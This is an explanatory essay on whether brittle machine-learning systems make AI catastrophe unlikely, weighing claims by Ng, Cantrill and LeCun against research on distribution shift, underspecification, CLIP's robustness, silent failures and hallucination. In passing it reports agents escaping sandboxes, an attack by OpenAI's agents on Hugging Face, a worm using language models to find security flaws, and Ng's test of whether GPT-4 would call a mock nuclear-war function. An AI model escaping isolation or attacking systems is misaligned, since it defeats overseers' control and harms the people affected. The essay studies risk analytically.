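# Brittle Machine Learning Systems as a Reason to Expect Low AI Catastrophe Risk

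## The argument from unreliable systems to low catastrophe risk

Machine learning systems learn tasks from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. People who build, deploy or maintain these systems often see them fail, and some conclude that such an unreliable technology is nowhere near able to cause a catastrophe. This is the brittleness argument. Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail abruptly when conditions differ from those in which engineers trained or tested it.

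Catastrophe here means the death of a large share of humanity, up to extinction, or a permanent loss of human control. The definition excludes harms such as a wrong diagnosis or a biased loan decision, though several people who dismiss the risk of catastrophe take such harms seriously.

### From training to deployment

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. To train one, engineers feed it examples, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and use an algorithm to adjust the values to reduce the error. A language model learns this way to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually tune it further by having people rate its answers, training a second model to predict those ratings, and then training the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Scale refers to the size of a model and the amount of data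 and computation used to train it.

Engineers then test the model, typically on examples that they kept out of training. In *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, his statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023, Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, calls a model under test in a company's data centre a technology. It becomes an application once engineers build it into software for a purpose such as medical diagnosis. Releasing it for use is called deployment. After that, the inputs come from users and the world rather than from the engineers.

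An agent is a model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. In a simple setup, a developer gives the model a list of functions, such as one that sends an email. The model outputs the name of the function to run, and ordinary software runs it.

Practitioners complain of four failures in particular. The examples are invented, but they are of an everyday sort.

- Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. A bakery's sales forecast learned from ordinary weeks, and it goes badly wrong when roadworks close the street.
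- A silent failure is a wrong output that triggers no error message or alarm. Prices start to arrive in a different currency, and a house-valuation model goes on producing confident figures.
- A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as a departure time for a train that does not exist.
- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A spammer swaps a letter for a similar-looking digit and the filter lets the message through.

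### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Deployed machine learning systems are brittle.
2. More capable successors will stay brittle over the period in question.
3. A catastrophe requires a competence that brittle systems lack.

Conclusion: the probability of an AI catastrophe in that period is low.

Competence in premise 3 means dangerous competence, the level of capability and reliability a system would need to cause a catastrophe, either by its own action or in someone's hands. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, while reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it does it. A model that solves a hard problem once in ten attempts is capable of solving it but unreliable. The brittleness argument is about reliability, so it differs from the claim that AI lacks some ability altogether.

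Each premise can be false while the other two are true. Someone who denies premise 1 might say that the failures are confined to badly built products and that well-engineered systems already work dependably. Someone who denies premise 2 can accept every failure that practitioners report today while expecting the failures to diminish as systems scale or as engineers learn to catch them. A critic of premise 3 can agree that the systems will always be brittle but point out that an attacker who can try a hundred times needs only one success, and that a mediocre system with access to something important can do damage by accident (a worry of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus). Refuting any of the premises would remove this reason for thinking the risk is low, but would not show that the risk is high.

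Premise 2 also fixes how far the conclusion reaches. If brittleness lasts ten years, the argument covers ten years and leaves the eleventh open. Confidence in the premise matters as much as its length, because the total probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(brittle) × P(catastrophe if brittle) + P(not brittle) × P(catastrophe if not brittle)

Suppose, for illustration, that a practitioner is 80% sure that systems will stay brittle over the period, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% if they do and 10% if they do not. The total chance is then 0.08% plus 2%, or about 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which premise 2 is false. At 99% confidence, the total falls to about 0.2%. So even a practitioner who is right about every failure in today's systems still needs to explain why those failures will last.

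### What the builders argue

Ng, the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill and the AI researcher Yann LeCun all dismiss the risk of extinction from AI and speak from experience of building things. None of them states the three premises together, and much of what they say relies on other arguments.

Ng's early version of the argument relied mostly on dangerous AI being far off. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from his time at the Chinese search company Baidu, he spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology" and said he saw no realistic path from that work to software that turns evil. He compared preventing such software to fighting overpopulation on Mars, a problem perhaps hundreds of years away that nobody could usefully work on yet. His technical evidence was that translation programs had taken in nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence and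 still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He inferred that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. This evidence concerns how inefficiently the programs learned. It also predates large language models and can't support premise 2 today.

In *Existential Risk?* (2023), Ng responded to a public statement from that year, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He listed "inaccurate outputs" among AI's real risks, next to bias and job displacement, but he treated them as a harm to reduce, not as a reason why catastrophe is out of reach. He could not see how AI would cause extinction. He also passed on a remark by the computer scientist Chris Manning that a large, quiet majority of the field builds useful software and does not share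 the fear, a claim that surveys of practitioners can test. Later that year, in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023), Ng objected that the arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen" and that nobody can prove a negative. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024), he turned to the money and attention that alarm brings, but neither complaint depends on how often models fail.

Ng's Senate statement estimates the probability of human extinction over the next 100 years by multiplying the probabilities of three steps: a leading system goes rogue (less than 1 in 1,000), other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1 in 100), and the rogue system gains the means to wipe out humanity (less than 1 in 100). The product is less than 1 in 10 million. He offers the figures to illustrate the method and admits that the assumptions are debatable. Multiplying the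 figures implicitly assumes that each is the probability of its step given that the earlier steps have happened. If the other leading systems were trained similarly and share the rogue system's flaw, 1 in 100 is too low for the probability that they fail to stop it.

The bigger difficulty with using this estimate in the brittleness argument is that the 1 in 1,000 figure is based on confidence in AI systems' reliability. Ng justifies it by saying that advanced systems already know they should obey the law and avoid harm. A practitioner who thinks models break without warning can't consistently use that figure, and replacing it with 1 in 10 raises the product to 1 in 100,000.

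Ng's own experiment also tested a model's choices rather than its competence. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023), he describes giving OpenAI's GPT-4 a mock function for starting a global nuclear war, telling it to cut carbon emissions, and adding that humans were the biggest cause of them. Over numerous attempts with different wordings, GPT-4 never called the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign on climate change. The model could have started the mock war with a single function call, so only its good behaviour in this setup prevented it from doing so.

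Ng's argument about deliberate attacks rests on the amount of work they take. If a tool speeds up steps that make up a tenth of the effort behind a bioweapon, at least nine tenths of the effort remains. B. Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at the Indian university IIT Madras, makes a similar point about real-world effects in general. He told Warrier (2026), in *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*, that a long set of decisions has to come first. Both observations support premise 3 by suggesting that the task is long, but they don't show that AI would fail at it.

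Ng came nearest to the brittleness argument in August 2026, when he appeared with Hinton and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li at the AI4 conference in Las Vegas. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports him saying that generative AI might offer one or two decent ideas in a brainstorm along with several "ridiculous" ones. He said people have context from decades of conversation and work, and he saw no plausible path for AI to close that gap "for many decades". He was describing uneven performance now and predicting a lasting human advantage, which are roughly premises 1 and 2. But he was talking about jobs and discouraged students. On catastrophe, he objected to portraying AI as a separate species that could take over, and he accused leading labs of spreading fear to get laws against freely available models.

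Li's complaint was about rhetoric. She asked for "science, not science fiction" and called AI a tool. Hinton pointed to things that systems had already done. He said that agents at prominent companies had escaped from sandboxes (closed computing environments meant to isolate them), and that University of Toronto researchers had reported a computer worm that uses language models to look for new security flaws. A conventional worm looks for the same flaw each time. One can accept Ng's verdict on the brainstorm and still think that Hinton's examples count against premise 3.

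By October 2026 Ng's case was mainly about control. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that he described an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, as "engineering problems to be solved". He said that nobody controls aeroplanes perfectly, but engineers kept finding and fixing faults until control was pretty good, and that AI is now in the middle of that process. This view is hard to reconcile with premise 2. If engineers make agents steadily more dependable, the agents will not stay brittle, and any protection that came from their brittleness will disappear. Ng could hold that models will become well behaved while remaining poor at long, difficult tasks, but he would need a separate reason for each claim.

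Cantrill, a co-founder of the computer maker Oxide, argues much more directly for premise 3 in *Intelligence is not enough* (2023), a talk at the Monktoberfest conference. He starts by asking how extinction would happen. He sets nuclear weapons aside because serious people have thought about them for decades, which leaves a program that creates a novel bioweapon or molecular nanotechnology. He argues that either would be a feat of engineering, surely harder than building a new computer, which his company had just done.

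At one stage, Cantrill's team had a processor that would not start. It repeated its power-on sequence after every 1.25 seconds of inactivity, although the power supply looked fine. After several weeks, the engineers found that the voltage regulator adjusted the voltage on request but never sent the message to confirm it, and that the chipmaker's test tool did not check for the message. A network card also came up properly only after a second reset, which older firmware happened to perform. In cases like these, Cantrill says, the breakthrough was often something that "shouldn't" have worked. He credits his team's resilience, rigour, teamwork, optimism and curiosity, and says that intelligence alone would not have been enough. He argues that because programs lack these qualities, AI "cannot engineer autonomously" and the extinction risk is "de minimis", though he accepts that AI can worsen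 racism and economic dislocation.

Cantrill's argument is about recovering from mistakes. Oxide's engineers were wrong for weeks at a time but recovered and shipped the machine. This is a useful correction to the brittleness argument, because frequent failure rules out a large undertaking only if the failures go unnoticed or unrepaired. Whether programs can recover in this way is an empirical question. Cantrill answered it in October 2023, but Buntz writes that by August 2026 coding agents were moving rapidly into everyday software development. In *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*, the podcast host Liron Shapira (2025) flatly rejects the idea that engineering in the physical world is too complex for AI.

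LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in February 2023 that a house cat has far more common sense and understanding of the world than any large language model. In the same post, which Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces, he wrote that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before that of humans, and that something big was still missing. He later told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that appear in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, that a cat understands how its physical surroundings work, keeps lasting memories, and can plan and reason to some extent. His argument is that AI lacks important capabilities, and it would hold even if language models never made an error at the things they can do. Language Log adds the caveat that "smart" covers many different abilities, and that cats cannot summarise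 the news. A system could have less common sense than a cat and still be better at the skills needed to attack a computer network.

LeCun's argument has also shifted towards control. Forlini (2026) interviewed him after the Hugging Face attack for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. El Destape's *Está delirando* summarises his explanation that the agents did what their designers had built them to do, in environments that nobody had properly isolated. On this account, the fault was human. This may be right, but it assumes that the agents were able to carry out the attack, so it does not support premise 3.

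LeCun combined the two lines of argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026. The Korean journalist Park Ji-eun quotes him in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026) as saying that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. Separately, he said that AI which depends on what it has learned does not understand the real world well enough, and that robots will need an entirely new kind of system to do things they weren't trained to do. This complaint about distribution shift is the closest he comes to premise 1.

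## Distribution shift and the loss of accuracy on new data

LeCun complained in Seoul that AI depends on what it has learned, which is a limit in how engineers train and test models. A test on held-back examples gives a good estimate of a model's average error on further examples of the same kind. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way. But the estimate is reliable only if future examples come from the same source in the same proportions. If they don't, a low average error on the old examples guarantees little about the error on new ones.

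Two kinds of change can break the assumption. The inputs may change while the correct answer for each input stays the same, as when a clinic buys a different camera. Or the relation between input and answer may change, so that a sign that used to indicate disease no longer does.

An invented example shows the difference. A hospital has 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, half of them cancerous. Its doctors tend to circle suspicious lesions in ink, so ink appears on 475 of the 500 cancers and on 25 of the 500 harmless lesions. A model that uses only the ink is right 95% of the time. Another model ignores the ink and uses the lesion's colour and shape. It is right on 90% of the 900 photographs from the hospital's main camera and on 50% of the 100 from an old one, which makes 86% overall. Training to minimise average error therefore favours the ink model. This is how the two would do elsewhere:

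| Where the model is used | Ink model | Colour-and-shape model |
|---|---|---|
| The training hospital | 95% | 86% |
| A clinic with the same inking habits, where 90% of photographs come from the old camera | 95% | 54% |
| A clinic with the original mix of cameras, where doctors ink half of all lesions at random | 50% | 86% |

In the clinic with the old camera, only the inputs have changed. The colour-and-shape model was always poor on such photographs, but they made up only a tenth of the training set, so they hardly affected its average accuracy. In the clinic with random inking, the relation between ink marks and cancer has changed. An ink mark used to mean a 95% chance of cancer, and now it means a 50% chance.

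A model can rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the conditions that users care about. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. More data from the same hospitals would not fix the problem, because relying on the ink improves accuracy on that data.

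### Models with equal scores

In the ink example, the wrong model fit the training data better than the right one. Often both fit equally well, and an arbitrary detail determines which one the engineers get. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that perform equally well on held-out data.

To show this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same data and code. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices during training. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images.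 The team also tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. Any two copies disagreed on about half of those images, compared with a quarter of the ordinary images from the same classes.

The team found a similar pattern in a medical model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies differed only in the random starting values for their final stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies gave almost equally trustworthy probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but the trustworthiness of their probabilities clearly differed for the new camera. So a hospital that carefully tests one copy may learn little about the next, even if the supplier changes nothing on purpose.

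The same experiments give early evidence on premise 2, the claim that more capable successors will stay brittle. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the image tests with a larger model that had first been trained on 300 million images. Its average accuracy was 55.5% on the pixelated images and 52.0% on ObjectNet, where ResNet-50 scored 25.9%. The differences in accuracy between copies shrank on pixelated images but grew on low-contrast ones, from a standard deviation of 0.8 points to 1.9. Engineers still could not tell from the ordinary test which copies would be more accurate under shift.

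### The sepsis model and the re-created ImageNet test

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, released a program to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the program's predictions against records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), and sepsis occurred in 7% of them.

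Epic's sepsis program scored 0.63 on the area under the curve, which means it gives a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Jercich wrote in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the result was substantially worse than Epic had reported and that the program missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients.

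Part of the discrepancy came from a change in how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The program also used antibiotics as a predictor, which may have been a shortcut like the ink, since a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

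Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version at the same sites. But the score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at one system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's alarm setting could miss many patients or get too many alerts. Even with the right setting, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

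The follow-up shows that engineers can reduce this kind of failure, though the improvement didn't come from scale. Epic changed the method and the predictors, and every site adjusted the new version to its own past patients before using it. The study therefore can't show how well the program would perform at a new hospital without that adjustment. As of 2026, practitioners still have good reason to distrust a vendor's accuracy figures.

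Epic's program had identifiable design faults. The re-created ImageNet test is harder to explain away because it was meant to match the original. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for about a decade to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original process. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions, and then ran existing models on 10,000 of the new images.

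Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 83% to 72%, and on a more lenient measure, which accepts the right label among five guesses, the loss amounted to about five years of progress in the field. Chance could not explain a drop of this size. Another suspect was overuse of the old test. Researchers had tuned their models against the same images for years and might have fitted them to quirks of those images. In that case, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained slightly more:

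accuracy on new test = 1.11 × accuracy on original test − 20.2 points

A model that scored 60% on the original test would score about 46.4% on the new one, a drop of 13.6 points, while a model that scored 80% would drop 11.4 points, to about 68.6%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. People do about equally well on the original and new images.

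The particular models tested are now outdated, but the formula is still relevant to premise 2 because it describes how ordinary progress affected the problem at the time. Accuracy on new images rose steadily, while the gap in accuracy between old and new images closed very slowly.

### Effective robustness

A model can improve on shifted data simply because it has improved at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed a measure called effective robustness. It is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its accuracy on ordinary data predicts:

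effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

Here β is the trend that standard models follow. By the ImageNet formula above, a model that scores 80% on the original test should score 68.6% on the new one. If it scores 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. If it scores 68.6%, it is still a better model than one that scores 60%, but it is no more robust than its accuracy on the original test predicts.

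Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Most techniques designed to make models robust gave no benefit on naturally occurring shifts, even when they helped with artificial noise or blur. The exception was training on larger and more diverse data, but the gains on the new ImageNet test and similar sets were inconsistent and small, at most about two points among the more accurate models. One model trained on 300 million images gained 1.1 points, while another trained on the same images scored slightly below the trend.

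Low effective robustness is weaker support for premise 2 than it may appear, because accuracy on shifted data can become high even while the gap persists. Dangerous competence depends more on whether a system performs well enough in new conditions than on whether it performs as well as it did in the old ones. A tool that works 95% of the time in testing and only 85% in use is still useful to an attacker if 85% is enough for the attack.

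### CLIP and the value of broad training data

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that performed well above the trend. CLIP learned to match images with their captions from 400 million pairs on the web. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, so it needs no training on ImageNet itself. On seven sets of naturally shifted images, CLIP models cut the gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones by up to 75%.

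The team then used ImageNet's training images to fit a simple classifier to CLIP's output. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Engineers who tune a general model to one company's data could easily make the same mistake, improving the test score without making the model more robust.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested possible causes of CLIP's robustness. The researchers trained one model on ImageNet photographs with captions and another on the same photographs with class labels, and found that the captions made no difference to robustness. After ruling out the other candidates, including the number of images, they attributed almost all of CLIP's advantage to the diversity of its training data. However, *Quality Not Quantity*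 (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) found that training a model on two data sources gives it robustness somewhere between what each source gives alone.

This left two possible explanations for CLIP's success. Diverse data might teach a model features that work in new conditions, or the web might contain so many sketches, paintings and odd photographs that the test conditions were already familiar to the model. The difference matters a great deal for premise 2. If the first explanation is right, scale should help with situations that nobody anticipated, whereas if the second is right, models stay brittle and engineers are only widening the range of conditions that the training data covers.

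In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that near-copies of the test images in the training data could not explain CLIP's success on a standard test of sketches. They added ImageNet's training set to a public collection of about 200 million web images, removed the 8.3 million web images that resembled the test sketches more closely than any ImageNet image did, and retrained CLIP on the rest. Its accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary images, would get about 14%.

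The experiment had left many other drawings in place, so a model facing a sketch of a dog might still have learned from sketches of cats. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed drawings, paintings and graphics of every subject, leaving 57 million photographs. CLIP trained on these scored 17.8% on cleaned-up tests of drawings and similar pictures, compared with 39.6% when trained on the same number of unfiltered images. On ordinary photographs, the filtered version did slightly better. The loss was about equally severe for every amount of data from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing drawings.

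Together, the two experiments show that CLIP can recognise a new object in a style it knows but does much worse when the whole style is unfamiliar. It did learn something transferable from photographs, since 17.8% is far above chance and models that had seen more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy. But most of its apparent robustness to drawings came from training on drawings. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) offers a similar explanation for medical scans, where diverse training data seemed to help by making the test scans less unfamiliar. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard models outside the natural shifts on which its reputation for robustness was based.

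This evidence favours a limited version of premise 2. Broad training makes models brittle in far fewer situations, but it helps much less in situations the training data leave out. The experiments tested image classifiers and date from 2024 or earlier, so they can't establish how a language model or agent of 2026 copes with unfamiliar tasks. To run the same test on such a system, researchers would have to sort its whole training set, remove a category and retrain it, which only the developer could do for most leading models.

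### Whether a catastrophe requires unfamiliar conditions

The brittleness argument also has to show that causing a catastrophe would take a model outside its training data, since that is where the model is weak. There are reasons to think it would. No training set contains a record of an AI system permanently taking control from humans, and an attempt would change the conditions as victims disconnected machines or closed accounts. The sepsis program needed adjustment at each new hospital even though the staff were cooperating. A system working against people could not rely on such help.

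However, an unprecedented event can consist of familiar steps. The web has many examples of writing software, composing persuasive messages and following technical procedures. In the 2023 experiment, CLIP performed fairly well on new combinations of known objects and known styles. This is only suggestive, since labelling a picture takes one step and a catastrophe would take many. Still, a practitioner can't infer that a system will fail at a plan just because nobody has carried it out before.

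Distribution shift does not always remove a system's competence. The best ImageNet model still classified 72% of the new images correctly, and a drop in accuracy of that size would cause failure only in tasks with little room for error. In some cases, a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, which would make the shift dangerous.

Training on nearly everything therefore weakens this part of the argument considerably. Someone who relies on models failing on new data now has to name a step that a catastrophe requires and that training data do not cover, and explain why nobody will fill the gap. Filling it can be fairly easy. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced 13 million of their 57 million photographs with drawings and similar pictures, accuracy on such pictures rose from 17.8% to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs fell by less than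 one point. A developer who wants a model to be good at some kind of work can add examples of it in the same way, if any exist.

The more durable gaps are in things that nobody has written down, such as the fault in Cantrill's voltage regulator, which had escaped the chipmaker's own test tool. A system has to learn such things from a handful of observations, and CLIP was poor at this. When Radford and colleagues asked people to identify breeds of cats and dogs, one sample picture of each breed raised their average accuracy from 54% to 76%. CLIP scored 93.5% on that task without any examples, but on ImageNet, a classifier built on its output needed 16 labelled examples of each class to match what CLIP did with none. That was a crude way of learning from examples, and agents that can run an experiment and read the result have better methods. How well they use those methods matters more to the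 brittleness argument than their accuracy on a fixed set of unfamiliar pictures.

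## Silent failure and hallucination

An agent can learn from a failed experiment only if it can tell from the result that something went wrong. Cantrill's engineers were wrong for weeks but still finished their computer, because they could not overlook a machine that would not start. Machine learning systems often fail without such a clear sign, which bears directly on premise 3, the claim that causing a catastrophe requires a competence that brittle systems lack.

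Ordinary software often stops when something goes wrong. A program that tries to open a missing file, for example, halts with an error message. A trained model contains hardly any instructions that can fail this way, because it multiplies and adds numbers, and it can do that with any numbers in the right format. A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs produces two probabilities that add up to 100%. Given a photograph of a bus, it still divides the 100% between cat and dog, and it may put nearly all of it on one of them. A language model likewise computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, whether or not its training data contained the answer.

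To check each output, engineers would need a rule for what a correct one looks like. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) points out that engineers need machine learning in exactly the cases where they can't write the desired behaviour as program logic. A simple check that rejects negative house prices would still accept a believable price that is far too high.

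Conventional programs can also keep running while doing the wrong thing, so the contrast with machine learning is one of degree. The same paper describes how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

### How engineers find silent failures

Sculley and colleagues at Google wrote about machine learning systems that had been in use for some time. They borrowed the idea of technical debt, the extra work that engineers create for later when they take shortcuts to build something quickly, and argued that machine learning systems are especially prone to a hidden kind that "compounds silently". For example, if one of a model's inputs has always been slightly wrong, the model learns to compensate. When another team corrects the input, the model goes on compensating and its predictions get worse, although both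 teams' programs run without error. Similarly, a company might change its product numbers and feed a model both the old and the new ones. If the model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products, its predictions for them can get worse when somebody deletes the code that supplies those numbers a year later.

Nobody would find either fault by examining the model alone, because both come from how the parts fit together. Other teams may also be using a model's output without telling its owners, so changing the model can damage systems its engineers don't know about.

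Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) about what happens after deployment. One of them, who worked on autonomous vehicles, remembered a large code change that flipped the correct answers in the training data. A colleague noticed the mistake while reading the code. If the change had gone through, accuracy would have dropped only slightly, and the engineer could think of no other way anyone would have found the mistake.

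Engineers can catch such errors by comparing predictions with what actually happened, but they often learn the outcomes late. One engineer in finance waited at least two weeks for them and sometimes never got them. In the meantime, engineers watch for indirect signs, such as inputs that no longer resemble the training data. If they put an alarm on every input and output, some alarm is nearly always going off. One engineer said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and that people typically ignored most of them. None of the 18 engineers said their company had found a setting that caught real failures without too many false alarms.

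Engineers limit the damage from model failures with measures that work even when nobody understands why the model failed. Many companies release a new model in stages, sometimes starting with a "shadow" stage in which it makes live predictions that no user sees. Engineers also keep an older or simpler model ready to take over, and some retrain on fresh data every day. Others add hand-written rules that block certain outputs.

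The interviews are good evidence for premise 1, that deployed systems are brittle, though a sample of 18 people recruited through professional networks and open calls can't show how common each failure is. They give less support to premise 2, that more capable successors will stay brittle. The autonomous-vehicle engineer said that replacing many small models with fewer, bigger ones removed whole classes of bugs, but bigger models would not make the correct answers arrive sooner or the alarms more informative. The engineers' remedies also show that a company can run a fairly dependable service on an undependable model, so evidence about models doesn't settle how complete systems behave.

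One of the hand-written rules made a customer-support chatbot withhold replies that contained times. Without the rule, if a customer asked when a business opened, the language model might suggest "9 am" despite having no information about the opening hours. The rule was meant to filter out hallucinations, which are the form silent failure takes in language models.

### Why language models make things up

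In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech tested DeepSeek-V3, a leading freely available model. They asked it for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers attribute such answers partly to the statistics of training and partly to the way developers grade models.

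The statistical argument concerns pretraining, when a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge collection of text. The researchers assume, generously, that everything in the text is true. They then imagine a test in which half the statements come from that text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The task is to tell which are valid.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E possible falsehoods, the rule is to accept a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Now suppose the model wrongly accepts a tenth of the falsehoods. Each of these has a probability above 1/E, and there are E/10 of them, so together they have a probability above one tenth. The model will therefore produce a falsehood more than 10% of the time when it generates text. Yet falsehoods make up only half the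 test, so these mistakes add just 5 percentage points to its error rate. That is where the factor of 2 in the result comes from:

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

A similar argument covers valid statements that the model wrongly rejects. V is the number of valid statements, and V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model generates statements above the 1/E threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would bring them closer to the text.

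A model that can't recognise false statements of some kind will also generate them. Spelling mistakes are rare because spelling has patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays have no such patterns. For facts like these, the researchers use Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the theorem's correction terms apart from δ lower that figure by only about one percentage point.

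What counts as "wrong" depends on the version of this framework. *Innovation*, a theoretical paper from 2026, notes that an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no notion of truth apart from the source text, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 proof is more flexible and can count as errors any set of plausible statements that never occur in the training text.

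For premise 2, the bound supports a narrower claim than "language models will always hallucinate", because it applies only to models straight after pretraining. More text alone will not remove the problem, since a larger collection also includes more obscure people who are mentioned only once. But Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates, because it looks up answers in a fixed database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". The practical question is whether developers can get a useful model to do the same.

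### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers could teach a model to admit ignorance when they tune it after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that popular tests discourage this. Of the ten tests they examined, nine mark each answer either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess is worth 0.3 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know". Over 100 such questions, guessing earns about 30 points and produces about 70 false statements. If each wrong answer instead loses one point, a guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and the model scores higher by abstaining.

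Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence threshold, t, in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then pays off only when the chance of being right exceeds t. For a model that is 30% confident, the results are:

| Threshold stated in the test | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.3 | Guess |
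| 20% | 0.25 | +0.125 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | Abstain |

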